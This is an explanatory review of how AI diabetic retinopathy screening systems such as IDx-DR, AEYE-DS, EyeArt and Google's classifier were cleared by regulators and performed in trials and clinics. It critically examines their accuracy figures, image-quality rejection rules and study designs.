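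The FDA found iPredict-DR substantially equivalent to its predicate, IDx-DR, without requiring it to match the 87.4% sensitivity observed in IDx-DR's own trial. The summary of iPredict-DR on Innolitics reports a sensitivity of 85.6%, with an interval from 80% to 90%, and a specificity of 91.8%. That sensitivity corresponds to 31 missed cases among 215 people with more than mild retinopathy. The two trials had different patients, so the gap in sensitivity may not reflect a real difference between the devices.

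### When old photographs are enough

The June 2021 version of IDx-DR had a new interface that guided operators through the photographs one at a time and immediately flagged poor quality. The company states in its summary, reproduced by Innolitics, that these changes did not affect clinical performance, and the FDA cleared them without new accuracy data. The company also ran a usability test, in which people with no experience of the software were able to take four good photographs. This test is sensible evidence for a change of interface, but better guidance might also alter which photographs reach the classifier, probably for the better, and the test does not measure that effect.

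For version 2.3, the company replaced the algorithm that decides whether photographs are good enough to read, then ran the new version on images from the original trial. Of the 892 people who completed that trial, 850 had both stored images and a usable reference grade. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reproduces the results.

| | Original version | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Result from the first photographs, of 850 people | 533 | 552 |
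| Result from the final photographs, of 850 people | 819 | 809 |
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 171 of 195 (87.7%) |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 553 of 614 (90.1%) |
| Sensitivity with rejected patients counted as missed | 173 of 203 (85.2%) | 171 of 203 (84.2%) |

Sensitivity rose from 87.4% to 87.7%, even though the new version flagged two fewer people with disease. The percentage excludes people whose photographs were rejected, and the new version rejected those of eight people with disease, compared with five for the old version. These differences are too small to matter much, but anyone who saw only the percentages would think that the update had found more disease.

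A re-run is a good way to check whether an update has broken something. Both versions read the same eyes and are judged against the same reference standard, so differences between patients cannot explain a change in the results. A re-run is also cheap because nobody has to recruit and photograph hundreds of new people.

Testing version 2.3 on archived trial photographs cannot fully reproduce a clinic visit, because the original software influenced which photographs were taken. During the trial, operators stopped once the original quality check accepted a set. If version 2.3 rejects that set, the archive contains no later attempt for it to read, whereas an operator in a clinic would try again. The new version's final success rate of 95.2% may therefore be lower than it would be in a clinic.

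The archive also lacks some cases that matter for testing a new quality check. The original trial had 208 people with disease, including those whose photographs were rejected, but the re-run had 203. The re-run was therefore missing five of the 10 people with disease whose photographs the original software had rejected.

If developers reuse a test set, they may adjust the new software version to suit those patients, even without meaning to, because they know how an earlier version performed on them. Photographs from one camera provide no direct evidence of how the software performs with another, so companies adding cameras have generally taken new photographs of patients.

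### AEYE-DS and the second photograph

AEYE Health tested AEYE-DS on new patients at seven US sites and one in Israel. As in the IDx-DR trial, operators who had never photographed an eye used the Topcon NW400, and an independent reading centre supplied the reference standard from wide-field photographs. The main difference was that AEYE-DS could work from one photograph per eye, centred on the macula. To meet the company's goals, the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals had to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity.

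The FDA document reproduced by Innolitics gives these results for 57 people with more than mild retinopathy and 405 without.

| Photographs per eye | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 53 of 57, 93.0% (83.3–97.2%) | 370 of 405, 91.4% (88.2–93.7%) | Both |
| Two | 54 of 57, 94.7% (85.6–98.2%) | 359 of 405, 88.6% (85.2–91.4%) | Sensitivity only |

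Some summaries wrongly list the first row as using two photographs per eye. The error probably comes from the FDA document, which describes the main test as using two images, meaning one from each eye, but in one place mistakenly calls them two images per eye.

With the second photograph, the software detected one more person with disease and raised 11 more false alarms. In its summary, the company argues that the lower specificity poses no risk because patients with disease "will not be missed". But the software missed three of the 57 even with two photographs, and unnecessary referrals have drawbacks too. The clearance allows clinics to use either method.

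The interval for 53 out of 57 needs a better formula than the simple one for large studies, which gives 86% to nearly 100% here. The Wilson interval works better with small numbers and proportions close to 100%. With $\hat p = 53/57$, $n = 57$ and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.903 \pm 0.070$$

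or about 83% to 97%. With one more missed patient, 52 out of 57, the lower end would have been 81% and the trial would have failed. So the trial supports the claim that sensitivity exceeds 82%, but it does not establish that the true figure is above 90%.

The accuracy analysis also covers only 462 of the 531 people enrolled. The reported 99.1% of patients with usable photographs corresponds to 462 of 466, so unusable photographs account for only about four of the 69 people left out.

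### The same software in a hand-held camera

In April 2024 the FDA cleared AEYE-DS for use with the Optomed Aurora, a handheld camera. The detection algorithm was identical to the one already cleared, but AEYE Health still supplied two clinical studies done with the new camera. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report these studies and the original trial in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Dvey-Aharon is AEYE Health's chief executive.

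| Study | Camera | People enrolled | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Topcon NW400 | 531 | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) |
| AEYE-2 | Optomed Aurora | 317 | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) |
| AEYE-3 | Optomed Aurora | 362 | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) |

The paper's title claims "over 1,200 patients", but the three studies enrolled about 890 different people, because the 317 in AEYE-2 also took part in AEYE-1. The overlap could have been useful, since comparing two cameras on the same patients removes much of the chance variation. However, Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report only the overall accuracy for each camera, not how many patients received different results from the two.

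They also write that the results exceeded the goals of 82% and 87%. The observed percentages did so in all three studies. AEYE-1 used a stricter test, which required the lower end of the interval to exceed the goal. Under that test, neither hand-held study would have passed on sensitivity, and AEYE-3 would also have failed on specificity. The intervals are wide because each study had only about 40 people with disease. The FDA's summary (2024) reports that sensitivity in AEYE-3 was 90%, with the lower end of the interval at 77%, when the reference standard included OCT scans.

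Reassuringly, the system flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or higher in all three studies. About nine in ten people also needed no eye drops, compared with about three in four in the IDx-DR trial, which matters in primary care clinics where staff cannot give drops. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues also compare the system's sensitivity of 93% with 87% for IDx-DR, but AEYE-1 included so few people with disease that a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and the patients were different.

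The evidence on subgroups is thin. The AEYE-1 paper reports that 29% of participants were African American, but the FDA's summary gives 53%, which is the paper's figure for women. At 29%, about 17 African American participants would have had disease if it was equally common in every group. The researchers found no significant effect of race in any study, but with so few participants they could have missed a large one. The only significant difference in AEYE-3 was better performance in people under 55, while the only one in the IDx-DR trial was higher specificity in people over 65, so neither result is a good basis for expecting an age effect elsewhere.

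### EyeArt: two results for each eye

Eyenuk's EyeArt has had two outputs since its first clearance in 2020, one for more-than-mild retinopathy and one for vision-threatening disease, defined as macular oedema or retinopathy at ETDRS level 53 or higher. A clinic can use the second output to decide who needs an urgent appointment, whereas IDx-DR gives the same positive result to someone with a few haemorrhages and someone with proliferative disease.

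When Eyenuk added the Topcon NW400 for use with EyeArt, it ran a new prospective trial at six sites that had supplied no training photographs. Staff photographed participants' eyes with both the new camera and a Canon model that the FDA had already cleared. The University of Wisconsin's reading centre graded wide-field photographs without knowing EyeArt's results. The trial enrolled 246 people, and the accuracy analysis covered 336 eyes from 171 of them. The FDA's summary (2023) reports the sensitivities.

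| Disease | Canon | Topcon NW400 |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 70 of 73 eyes, 95.9% (90.4–100%) | 68 of 72 eyes, 94.4% (88.3–98.8%) |
| Vision-threatening disease | 30 of 31 eyes, 96.8% (90.0–100%) | 30 of 31 eyes, 96.8% (89.5–100%) |

Healio (2023) reported that EyeArt's specificity with the Topcon camera was 91.1% for more than mild retinopathy and 91.6% for vision-threatening disease. EyeArt could not read the Topcon photographs of two other eyes with more than mild retinopathy. Counting those eyes as missed lowers the sensitivity from 94% to 92%.

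This tests a new camera better than a separate trial with new patients would, because both cameras photographed the same eyes. The results show no sign of a large loss of performance, but they can't rule out a small one, and 31 eyes give little basis for confidence about the disease that matters most.

Eyenuk reported results per eye, while the IDx-DR and AEYE-DS trials reported them per person, so the percentages are not directly comparable. A person with disease in both eyes still gets a referral if the system misses one of them, which tends to make sensitivity higher per person. Specificity tends to be lower, because a healthy person has two chances of a false alarm. If false alarms in the two eyes were independent, a specificity of 91.1% per eye would become $0.911^2$, or 83%, per person. But a person's two eyes resemble each other, so the true figure probably lies between 83% and 91.1%.

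The participants were also 86% white. Eighteen were Black and one was Asian, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether the new camera works equally well across ethnic groups.

For the software update in the same submission, Eyenuk compared versions 2.1.0 and 2.2.0 on stored photographs of the eyes of 655 participants, according to the summary on Innolitics. It makes sense to use stored photographs to check whether new software behaves like the previous version, and new ones to check whether it works with a different camera.

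The submission also narrowed the group of people covered. The 2020 clearance covered people with no earlier diagnosis of *more than mild* retinopathy. The 2023 wording covers only people with no earlier diagnosis of any retinopathy, so it excludes those already known to have mild disease.

### Planning changes in advance

Under the special controls, a manufacturer must have a protocol for deciding when a change is large enough to require a new 510(k) submission. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews specified future changes as part of one application, and the company can then make them without seeking another clearance. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise such plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

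For a company that wants to add cameras, the plan would work roughly like this:

1. The company describes the planned changes. It might ask to add desktop cameras with a 45-degree view and a minimum resolution, while keeping the same network, operating threshold, patients and definition of disease.
2. It writes a test protocol. This would fix the number of patients, the reference standard and the pass marks before testing starts, and might require photographs of the same people with the old and new cameras. It would also state how the company will update the instructions and tell clinics.
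3. It assesses the impact. The company sets out the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the tests control the risks, and considers what could happen if several changes accumulate.
4. The FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application. If it authorises the plan, the company later runs the tests and may add a camera that passes. A camera that fails, or that falls outside the description, cannot go on sale with the system under the plan.

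The pass marks largely determine how well the protocol protects patients. If the protocol copied AEYE-1's sensitivity test, with 57 people with disease and a goal of 82%, a camera that gave a true sensitivity of 90% would pass only about 31% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the company would need about 160 people with disease, or around 1,300 participants at the prevalence in AEYE-1. A company might prefer a lower pass mark to a larger trial, so the FDA has to judge whether the proposed mark is strict enough.

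Retinal systems have rarely used this option. The FDA database lists no authorised plan for EyeArt v2.2.0, and the listing *K240058 AEYE-DS* shows none for the hand-held clearance. Such plans are more common among other AI devices, though most still lack one. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026 and found 12 records that mentioned a plan.

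### What the FDA's draft guidance asks for

In January 2025 the FDA published broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering their development, testing and performance after sale. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, contains recommendations and does not bind companies.

Under the draft, companies should use test data that represent the intended patients, report performance by characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, and address differences between clinical sites and types of equipment. For most of these retinal trials, finding no statistically significant difference would be weak evidence of equal performance, because estimates from small subgroups are imprecise. For example, if AEYE-1 had 17 African American participants with disease and the system found 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 73% to 99%.

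The draft recommends that companies plan how they will detect and respond to a loss of performance from data drift, which is change over time in the data a device receives. For example, if a clinic began to screen older patients with more cataracts, accuracy could fall even though nobody had changed the software.

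## From test set to clinic: Google's classifier in Thailand

Between 2016 and 2022, Google and its medical partners published four studies of a retinal classifier. They tested it on stored photographs, compared it with Thailand's own graders, observed nurses using it, and measured its accuracy in working clinics. The classifier stayed fairly accurate throughout, but it rejected many of the photographs taken in the clinics, which was the main difficulty there.

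### The 2016 study

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained the classifier on 128,175 photographs from US screening sites and three Indian eye hospitals. A panel of 54 US ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times. IDx-DR has separate detectors for particular signs of disease, but Google's network learned only from the photographs and their grades, so nobody knows exactly which features it uses.

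The researchers tested the classifier on two further sets of photographs, 9,963 from US screening sites and 1,748 from three French hospitals. Panels of seven or eight ophthalmologists decided by majority vote which photographs showed referable disease. This was defined as moderate or worse retinopathy, fatty deposits close to the centre of the macula, or both.

The researchers had used the development data to choose two operating thresholds. One matched the ophthalmologists' specificity of about 98%, and they chose the other for the high sensitivity that screening needs.

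| Threshold and photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| High specificity, US | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| High specificity, France | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| High sensitivity, US | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| High sensitivity, France | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| High sensitivity, US, with ungradable photographs counted as referable | 96.7% | 84.0% |

The first four rows cover only photographs that the panel considered fully gradable. This excludes 1,158 US photographs, or 12%, and three French ones. The last row includes all the photographs. In that row, a photograph that the panel could read and judged healthy counts as a false alarm if the network classifies it as diseased or unreadable. By this measure there were about 1,270 false alarms, compared with about 535 among the gradable photographs. The paper's abstract gives only the first four rows.

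The majority vote also doesn't show how often the panel disagreed. All eight ophthalmologists agreed on only about a fifth of the US photographs with referable disease. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that the network may do less well on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss.

### Stored photographs from the Thai programme

Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok, for 4.5 million people with diabetes. The national screening programme, set up in 2013, aimed to screen at least 60% of patients but reached fewer than half each year, partly because it lacked trained graders.

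In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested a newer version of the network on photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 Thai health regions, taken with several makes of camera. For comparison, one experienced grader from each region read that region's photographs. Seven of the graders were ophthalmologists, five were nurses and one was a technician.

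The classifier's sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 96.8%, compared with 73.4% for the graders. Its specificity was slightly lower than theirs, at 95.6% against 98.0%. Individual graders' sensitivities ranged from 41% to 91%. Together the graders failed to refer 56 of 398 photographs showing proliferative disease, while the classifier missed 18.

The 96.8% is probably too high because of how the researchers built the reference standard. Retinal specialists reviewed the photographs on which the classifier and the grader disagreed about referable disease. Where the two agreed, their answer usually counted as correct, so disease that both had missed did not count against either. To estimate the effect, the specialists also reviewed about 1,250 randomly chosen photographs on which the two had agreed.

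| Moderate or worse retinopathy | Classifier | Regional graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity as first measured | 96.8% | 73.4% |
| Sensitivity after adjustment | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| Specificity after adjustment | 93.4% | 95.9% |

The adjustment raises the share of disease the classifier missed from 3% to 14%. The correction is rough because the specialists overturned the shared answer on only about 50 photographs in the sample. But the gap between the classifier and the graders barely changes, so the finding that the classifier detected more disease than the graders is more reliable than either estimate of its sensitivity.

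The comparison also excludes 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs (15%) because the classifier, the grader or both judged them ungradable. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the classifier's performance. A clinic has to decide what to do with patients whose photographs are ungradable, a decision that a study of stored photographs can avoid.

### What happened in the clinics

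The system already had European approval when nurses began using it. Verily, Google's partner in the project, obtained a CE mark for it in 2018, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. Most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal retina but did not know how to grade its severity. Before the system arrived, the nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and results typically came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent suspicious photographs by instant message and usually waited days for an answer.

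The new system could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic. But it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the *MIT Technology Review* article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Without drops, a patient's pupils open wide only in a dark room. In a brighter room, less of the camera's light reaches the retina, so parts of the photograph may be too dark.

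The system also applied a strict quality rule, based on the network's estimate of whether a photograph was gradable. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that it might reject a photograph with a blur or a dark area because the flaw could hide something important. A clinician might still feel able to read that photograph. The rejection rate probably also varied widely between clinics, since a review in Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% of images for the later prospective study.

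At first, patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Most Thai patients with diabetes live 100 kilometres or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work, so they could lose a day's pay and have to make a long journey. The nurses were frustrated at having to send away patients whose eyes they thought looked healthy, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit the photographs.

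Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload every image for processing elsewhere. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only 10 people in its first two hours.

During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether a referral was necessary. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. But it also took up the time of specialists, whose shortage had made automation attractive, and patients whose photographs were rejected presumably no longer got an immediate answer.

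The nurses also saw advantages. They hoped to improve their own reading by comparing it with the system's results, and some wanted the results as support when doctors dismissed their assessments. These views came from nurses at 11 clinics and were gathered largely by the developer's own staff, so they do not show how common each problem or benefit was, but they include problems that a test on stored photographs could not have revealed.

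### The prospective study

While Beede's team was observing the nurses, researchers in a larger study were measuring the classifier's accuracy. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. They excluded people already diagnosed with severe retinopathy or macular oedema, people who had had retinal laser treatment or surgery, and anyone whose eyes could not be photographed at all.

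The system gave its result and referral advice during the visit. A regional retina specialist then read every photograph to catch any mistakes the system made. A separate panel of three US retina specialists set the reference standard. The study tested for vision-threatening disease (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema), a higher cut-off than the moderate retinopathy counted in the two earlier studies.

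| Vision-threatening disease | System (95% interval) | Regional specialists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% (87.1–95.0%) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0%) |
| Specificity | 95.4% (94.1–96.7%) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7%) |

The system missed about 9% of the cases and the specialists about 15%, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce ($p = 0.024$). This comparison was harder than the one in 2019 because all the human readers this time were retina specialists.

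The confidence intervals are surprisingly wide for a study of 7,651 people. They are about as wide as one would expect from 190 patients with vision-threatening disease and 1,000 without, so the accuracy figures probably come from a sample of the participants. Given the reported sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value of 79.2% implies that about 16% of patients had vision-threatening disease. The negative predictive value should then be about 98%, but the published figure is 95.5%. The two predictive values therefore cannot describe the same mix of patients, and a health service should not plan its clinics around them.

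In the study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. Many of these referrals were probably for reasons other than sight-threatening disease, which earlier Thai studies had found in about 6% of people with diabetes. In a country with so few specialists, referring nearly one patient in three could create a long queue.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) accept that the system was accurate but call several of its expected benefits "implied but unproven", including better attendance after a referral and less work for human graders. They also point out that the programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so a service that paired the system with those graders might get different results.

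Use of the system has grown considerably since then. *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (Wang, 2025) announced plans for about a million free screenings in Thailand over 10 years. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reported that the classifier had provided more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026.

### Who bears the risk of a strict quality rule

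A classifier is most likely to misread blurred and dark photographs, so a rule that rejects them tends to raise measured accuracy without improving the network. The patients whose photographs it rejects are safe only if someone examines their eyes another way.

Those patients are often the ones automated screening is meant to help. In a Temple University study in Philadelphia, photographs from primary care were three times more likely to be unusable than those from eye clinics, as The Hospitalist reported.

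Despite the nurses' frustration, there is still a good case for a strict rule on image quality. A system that guesses from poor photographs will wrongly clear some patients with disease, whereas a patient whose photograph is rejected at least knows that they have no result. In the 2019 study, the classifier and the regional graders also disagreed about whether some photographs were gradable, and retinal specialists who reviewed a sample of these agreed with the classifier 71% of the time.

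Evaluators can compare the harms by following everyone who was photographed, including those who got no result. Suppose a programme photographs 10,000 people, of whom 10% have referable disease. A strict rule rejects the photographs of 2,000 people and a lenient one rejects those of 500, with the same prevalence among the people whose photographs are rejected. The classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 95% on good photographs, but 70% and 80% respectively on the 1,500 poorer sets that only the lenient rule accepts. Suppose also that 80% of people with a positive result see a specialist, but only 50% of those whose photographs were rejected do.

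| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity among people who get a result | 95% | 91% |
| People with disease whom the system wrongly clears | 40 | 85 |
| People with disease who see a specialist, of 1,000 | 708 | 717 |
| People without referable disease who make the journey | 1,188 | 729 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a rule can look better in an accuracy study without getting more people with disease to a specialist. The strict rule has higher sensitivity and wrongly clears fewer than half as many people, but slightly fewer people with disease reach a specialist and about 460 more people travel unnecessarily.

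The result depends heavily on attendance. Take someone with disease and a poor photograph. If the system rejects the photograph, the chance that this person sees a specialist is $a_r$, the attendance rate after a rejection. If the system reads it, the chance is $s \times a_p$, where $s$ is sensitivity on poor photographs and $a_p$ is attendance after a positive result. Rejection therefore gets more people with disease examined when

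$$a_r > s \times a_p$$

In the example, the break-even point is $0.7 \times 0.8$, or 56%. If people attended equally often after a rejection and after a positive result, rejection would always get more of them examined, because $s$ is below 100%. A lenient rule gets more people examined only if they take a positive result much more seriously than a failed photograph, or if appointments are harder to get after a rejection.

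A programme can measure both attendance rates from its own records. To find out how much disease goes undetected among patients whose photographs were rejected, it would also need to examine a random sample of them. This should preferably happen at the clinic where they were photographed, because patients who travel elsewhere of their own accord may differ from those who don't.

Remote review by a specialist, as in the revised Thai procedure, could reduce the harm from a strict rule. If specialists could interpret half of the rejected photographs in the example, about 1,000 people would no longer need an appointment just because their photographs had failed, but the programme would have to find specialists to review 2,000 more sets.

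## Independent tests at new sites: the Veterans Affairs comparison and after

Google staff took part in the Thai studies, and IDx paid for the trial of IDx-DR. Comparing the two products would also mean allowing for differences in patients, cameras and reference standards. According to Retinal Physician, the most informative comparison is to run all the products on the same photographs. A group led from the University of Washington did this with photographs from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care for military veterans.

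Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) invited 23 companies to take part in their *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*. Five completed the study and supplied seven algorithms between them. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* lists the five companies as Eyenuk and Retina-AI Health from the US, Airdoc from China, Retmarker from Portugal and OphtAI from France. IDx and Google were among the 18 that did not take part or did not finish.

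To encourage companies to join, the researchers agreed to hide who made which algorithm and labelled them A to G. All seven had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use. One had FDA authorisation. It must have been Eyenuk's, because the only other authorised product at the time was IDx-DR, but readers cannot tell which letter it was given. A hospital therefore couldn't use the results to choose or avoid a particular product. A later comparison in London named all eight of its systems.

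### Two hospital systems with the same camera

The researchers used 311,604 photographs of 23,724 veterans, taken in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018 with one camera model, the Topcon TRC-NW8. Each company sent a workstation loaded with locked software, which ran without an internet connection. No company had used these photographs for training or testing. The researchers included photographs that VA graders had found unreadable.

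| | Seattle | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 13,439 | 10,285 |
| Eye drops | Not routine | All patients |
| Visits with ungradable photographs | 16.2% | 2.5% |
| Visits with any retinopathy | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Visits with proliferative disease | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| African American patients | 12% | 49% |

Atlanta also trained its photographers extensively and retook poor photographs. About 95% of the patients were men.

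The VA refers anyone who has any retinopathy, even a single microaneurysm, or whose photographs are ungradable. US device trials used a much higher threshold, more than mild retinopathy, so the VA sensitivities are not comparable with the 87% from the IDx-DR trial.

The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the VA's original grades. The least sensitive algorithm would have cleared nearly half the patients whom VA graders referred.

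Lee and colleagues conclude that the algorithms did better overall in Atlanta, where negative predictive values ranged from 91% to 98%, compared with 78% to 91% in Seattle. This gap does not by itself show that accuracy differed, because negative predictive value depends heavily on how many patients count as positive. A system with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both cities would have a negative predictive value of 96% in Atlanta and 90% in Seattle.

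The paper attributes the difference in predictive values partly to the prevalence of retinopathy, which it gives as 30% in Seattle and 15% in Atlanta. Those percentages include ungradable photographs. Without them, the two sites had almost the same prevalence, and the remaining difference came mostly from the photographs. Dilating drops probably explain much of that difference, but Atlanta also had better-trained photographers and different patients, and the study cannot separate these effects.

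### What the expert graders found

The original VA grades contain mistakes, so the researchers had experts re-grade 735 visits. These came from a consecutive sample and a balanced sample that included 50 visits for each grade of retinopathy and 50 with ungradable photographs. A general ophthalmologist and two retina specialists graded the photographs independently, without seeing the original grades, and a retina specialist settled disagreements.

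Against this reference standard, the VA graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Only algorithm G was not significantly worse than the graders on either measure, with a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 81.3%. Algorithms E and F both reached a sensitivity of 92.7% but raised more false alarms than the graders. Algorithm A had the highest reported specificity, 90.0%, but missed more disease.

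The published confidence intervals, about 1.4 percentage points either side of these figures, are too narrow. Even if all 735 visits had been positive, the usual formula would give about 2.8 points either side. The small gap between algorithm G and the VA graders could easily be due to chance.

Among patients with gradable photographs, the VA graders missed nobody with moderate or worse retinopathy. The patients they did miss had mild disease or ungradable photographs. Algorithms E, F and G did nearly as well, and the published p-values imply that each missed at most two patients with moderate or worse retinopathy. Algorithms A, B and C missed significantly more than the graders.

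The worst result was algorithm A's sensitivity of 74.4% for proliferative disease. This figure and its p-value imply that the algorithm missed 11 of 43 cases, which gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of roughly 60% to 85%. The algorithms only had to separate any retinopathy from none, so algorithm A had classified those 11 patients as having no retinopathy. The other six algorithms were not significantly worse than the VA graders on proliferative disease, although 43 cases are too few to rule out a modest difference.

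The UK National Screening Committee's review rates this study among the three least biased and most applicable of the seven comparisons it examined in detail. The review's main criticism is that experts re-graded only about 2% of the images. The results also describe software supplied by 2020, and some of the companies have released new versions since. In 2021 the results showed that a product's approval or clinical use did not guarantee that it would match the graders it might replace.

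### IDx-DR at three other sites

IDx-DR was not in the VA comparison, but researchers have tested it in several countries. Dow, Khan and colleagues followed its use at seven clinics linked to Stanford University (*AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2023). Poschkamp and colleagues (2025) carried out the German comparison of IDx-DR with RetCAD at a specialist diabetes centre in Karlsburg, and the UK National Screening Committee's review gives their counts. The earliest of the three studies, by Verbraak, Abramoff and colleagues, tested IDx-DR in a Dutch primary care programme (*Diagnostic Accuracy of a Device for the Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2019).

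| | Stanford clinics, US | Karlsburg, Germany | Dutch primary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Topcon NW400 | Probably Topcon NW400, some Zeiss Visucam 500 | — |
| Eye drops | None | None | When needed |
| People screened | 1,222 visits by adults with diabetes | 1,802 patients | 1,616 people with type 2 diabetes |
| No result | 36% | 33% | — |
| Reference standard | Specialist eye examination with scans | Ophthalmologist's examination with drops | Expert grading |
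| Sensitivity | 21 of 22, 95.5% (87–100%) | 165 of 183, 90.2% (85–94%) | 79.4% |
| Specificity | 35 of 58, 60.3% (48–73%) | 798 of 962, 83.0% (80–85%) | 93.8% |

The Stanford accuracy figures for IDx-DR come from only 80 visits, and Dow and colleagues acknowledge that these patients were not a random sample. With those limits, IDx-DR appeared to detect the most disease at Stanford and raise the fewest false alarms in the Netherlands.

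IDx-DR gave a result at 776 visits, of which about 147 were positive and 629 negative. The accuracy figures include 44 of the positives (30%) but only 36 of the negatives (6%), because clinics mainly sent people for an examination when the system had flagged them. Oversampling positives raises measured sensitivity and lowers measured specificity.

The counts allow a rough correction. Of the 44 positives, 21 had more than mild retinopathy, and so did one of the 36 negatives. If those rates held for everyone with the same result, then

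$$\text{sensitivity} \approx \frac{147 \times \frac{21}{44}}{147 \times \frac{21}{44} + 629 \times \frac{1}{36}} \approx 80\%$$

The same method gives a specificity of about 89%, almost the same as in the original trial. So the apparent drop in specificity to 60% probably mostly reflected which patients came for an examination. The sensitivity estimate depends on a single missed patient, and allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 95%.

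### Photographs without a result

IDx-DR rejected about 4% of patients' photographs in the original trial, but roughly a third at Stanford and Karlsburg. The trial's use of pupil-dilating drops accounts for most of the gap, so the higher rate does not mean that the software had become worse. About a quarter of the patients who got a result in the trial had needed drops first. Without drops, about 27% of all patients would have had no result.

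Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR in the diagnosis*, studied 875 patients at the Karlsburg centre. They did not retake photographs after the software rejected a set, and 63% of patients got a result, the same percentage as got one from their first photographs in the original trial.

Hunfeld and colleagues report that only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres got a result. People with a result were 46 years old on average, compared with 61 for those whose photographs the software rejected. Cataracts and macular oedema also made a result less likely.

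Getting usable photographs also depended on the operator. One nurse could not obtain a full set from 16% of patients and another from 3%, although they may have seen different kinds of patients. A medical student's rejection rate fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. At Stanford, extra training raised the share of visits that produced a result from under two-thirds to over 70% in the second year.

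At Stanford, a single retina specialist could read 88% of the rejected photographs, and a panel judged 78% readable, whereas ophthalmologists in Hunfeld's study could read only about one in six. Stanford's final photographs may have been better because assistants could retake them up to four times. Its specialists may also have been more willing to grade poor photographs, but nobody has compared the two groups on the same photographs.

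At Karlsburg, IDx-DR gave no result for 84 of the 267 patients with more than mild retinopathy. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity from 90% to 62%. Counting every patient without a result as referred instead raises sensitivity to 93% but lowers specificity from 83% to 59%.

RetCAD gave a result for all the patients in this analysis. With its referral threshold tuned on these same patients, it had similar sensitivity (94%) and higher specificity (69%).

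The choice of counting rule has also made published results look more contradictory than they are. Dow and colleagues cite a German study in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of only 65.2%. The same figure appears in *Use of artificial intelligence in screening for diabetic retinopathy*, an earlier report from Karlsburg, as the sensitivity for severe disease when patients without usable photographs are included. Among patients with usable photographs, the sensitivity was 95.7%.

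### Patients and reference standards

The choice of reference standard can change measured accuracy even when the software and photographs stay the same. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes another Dutch study, in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another. The second scale had a lower threshold for referral, so it counted more patients with subtle disease as positive.

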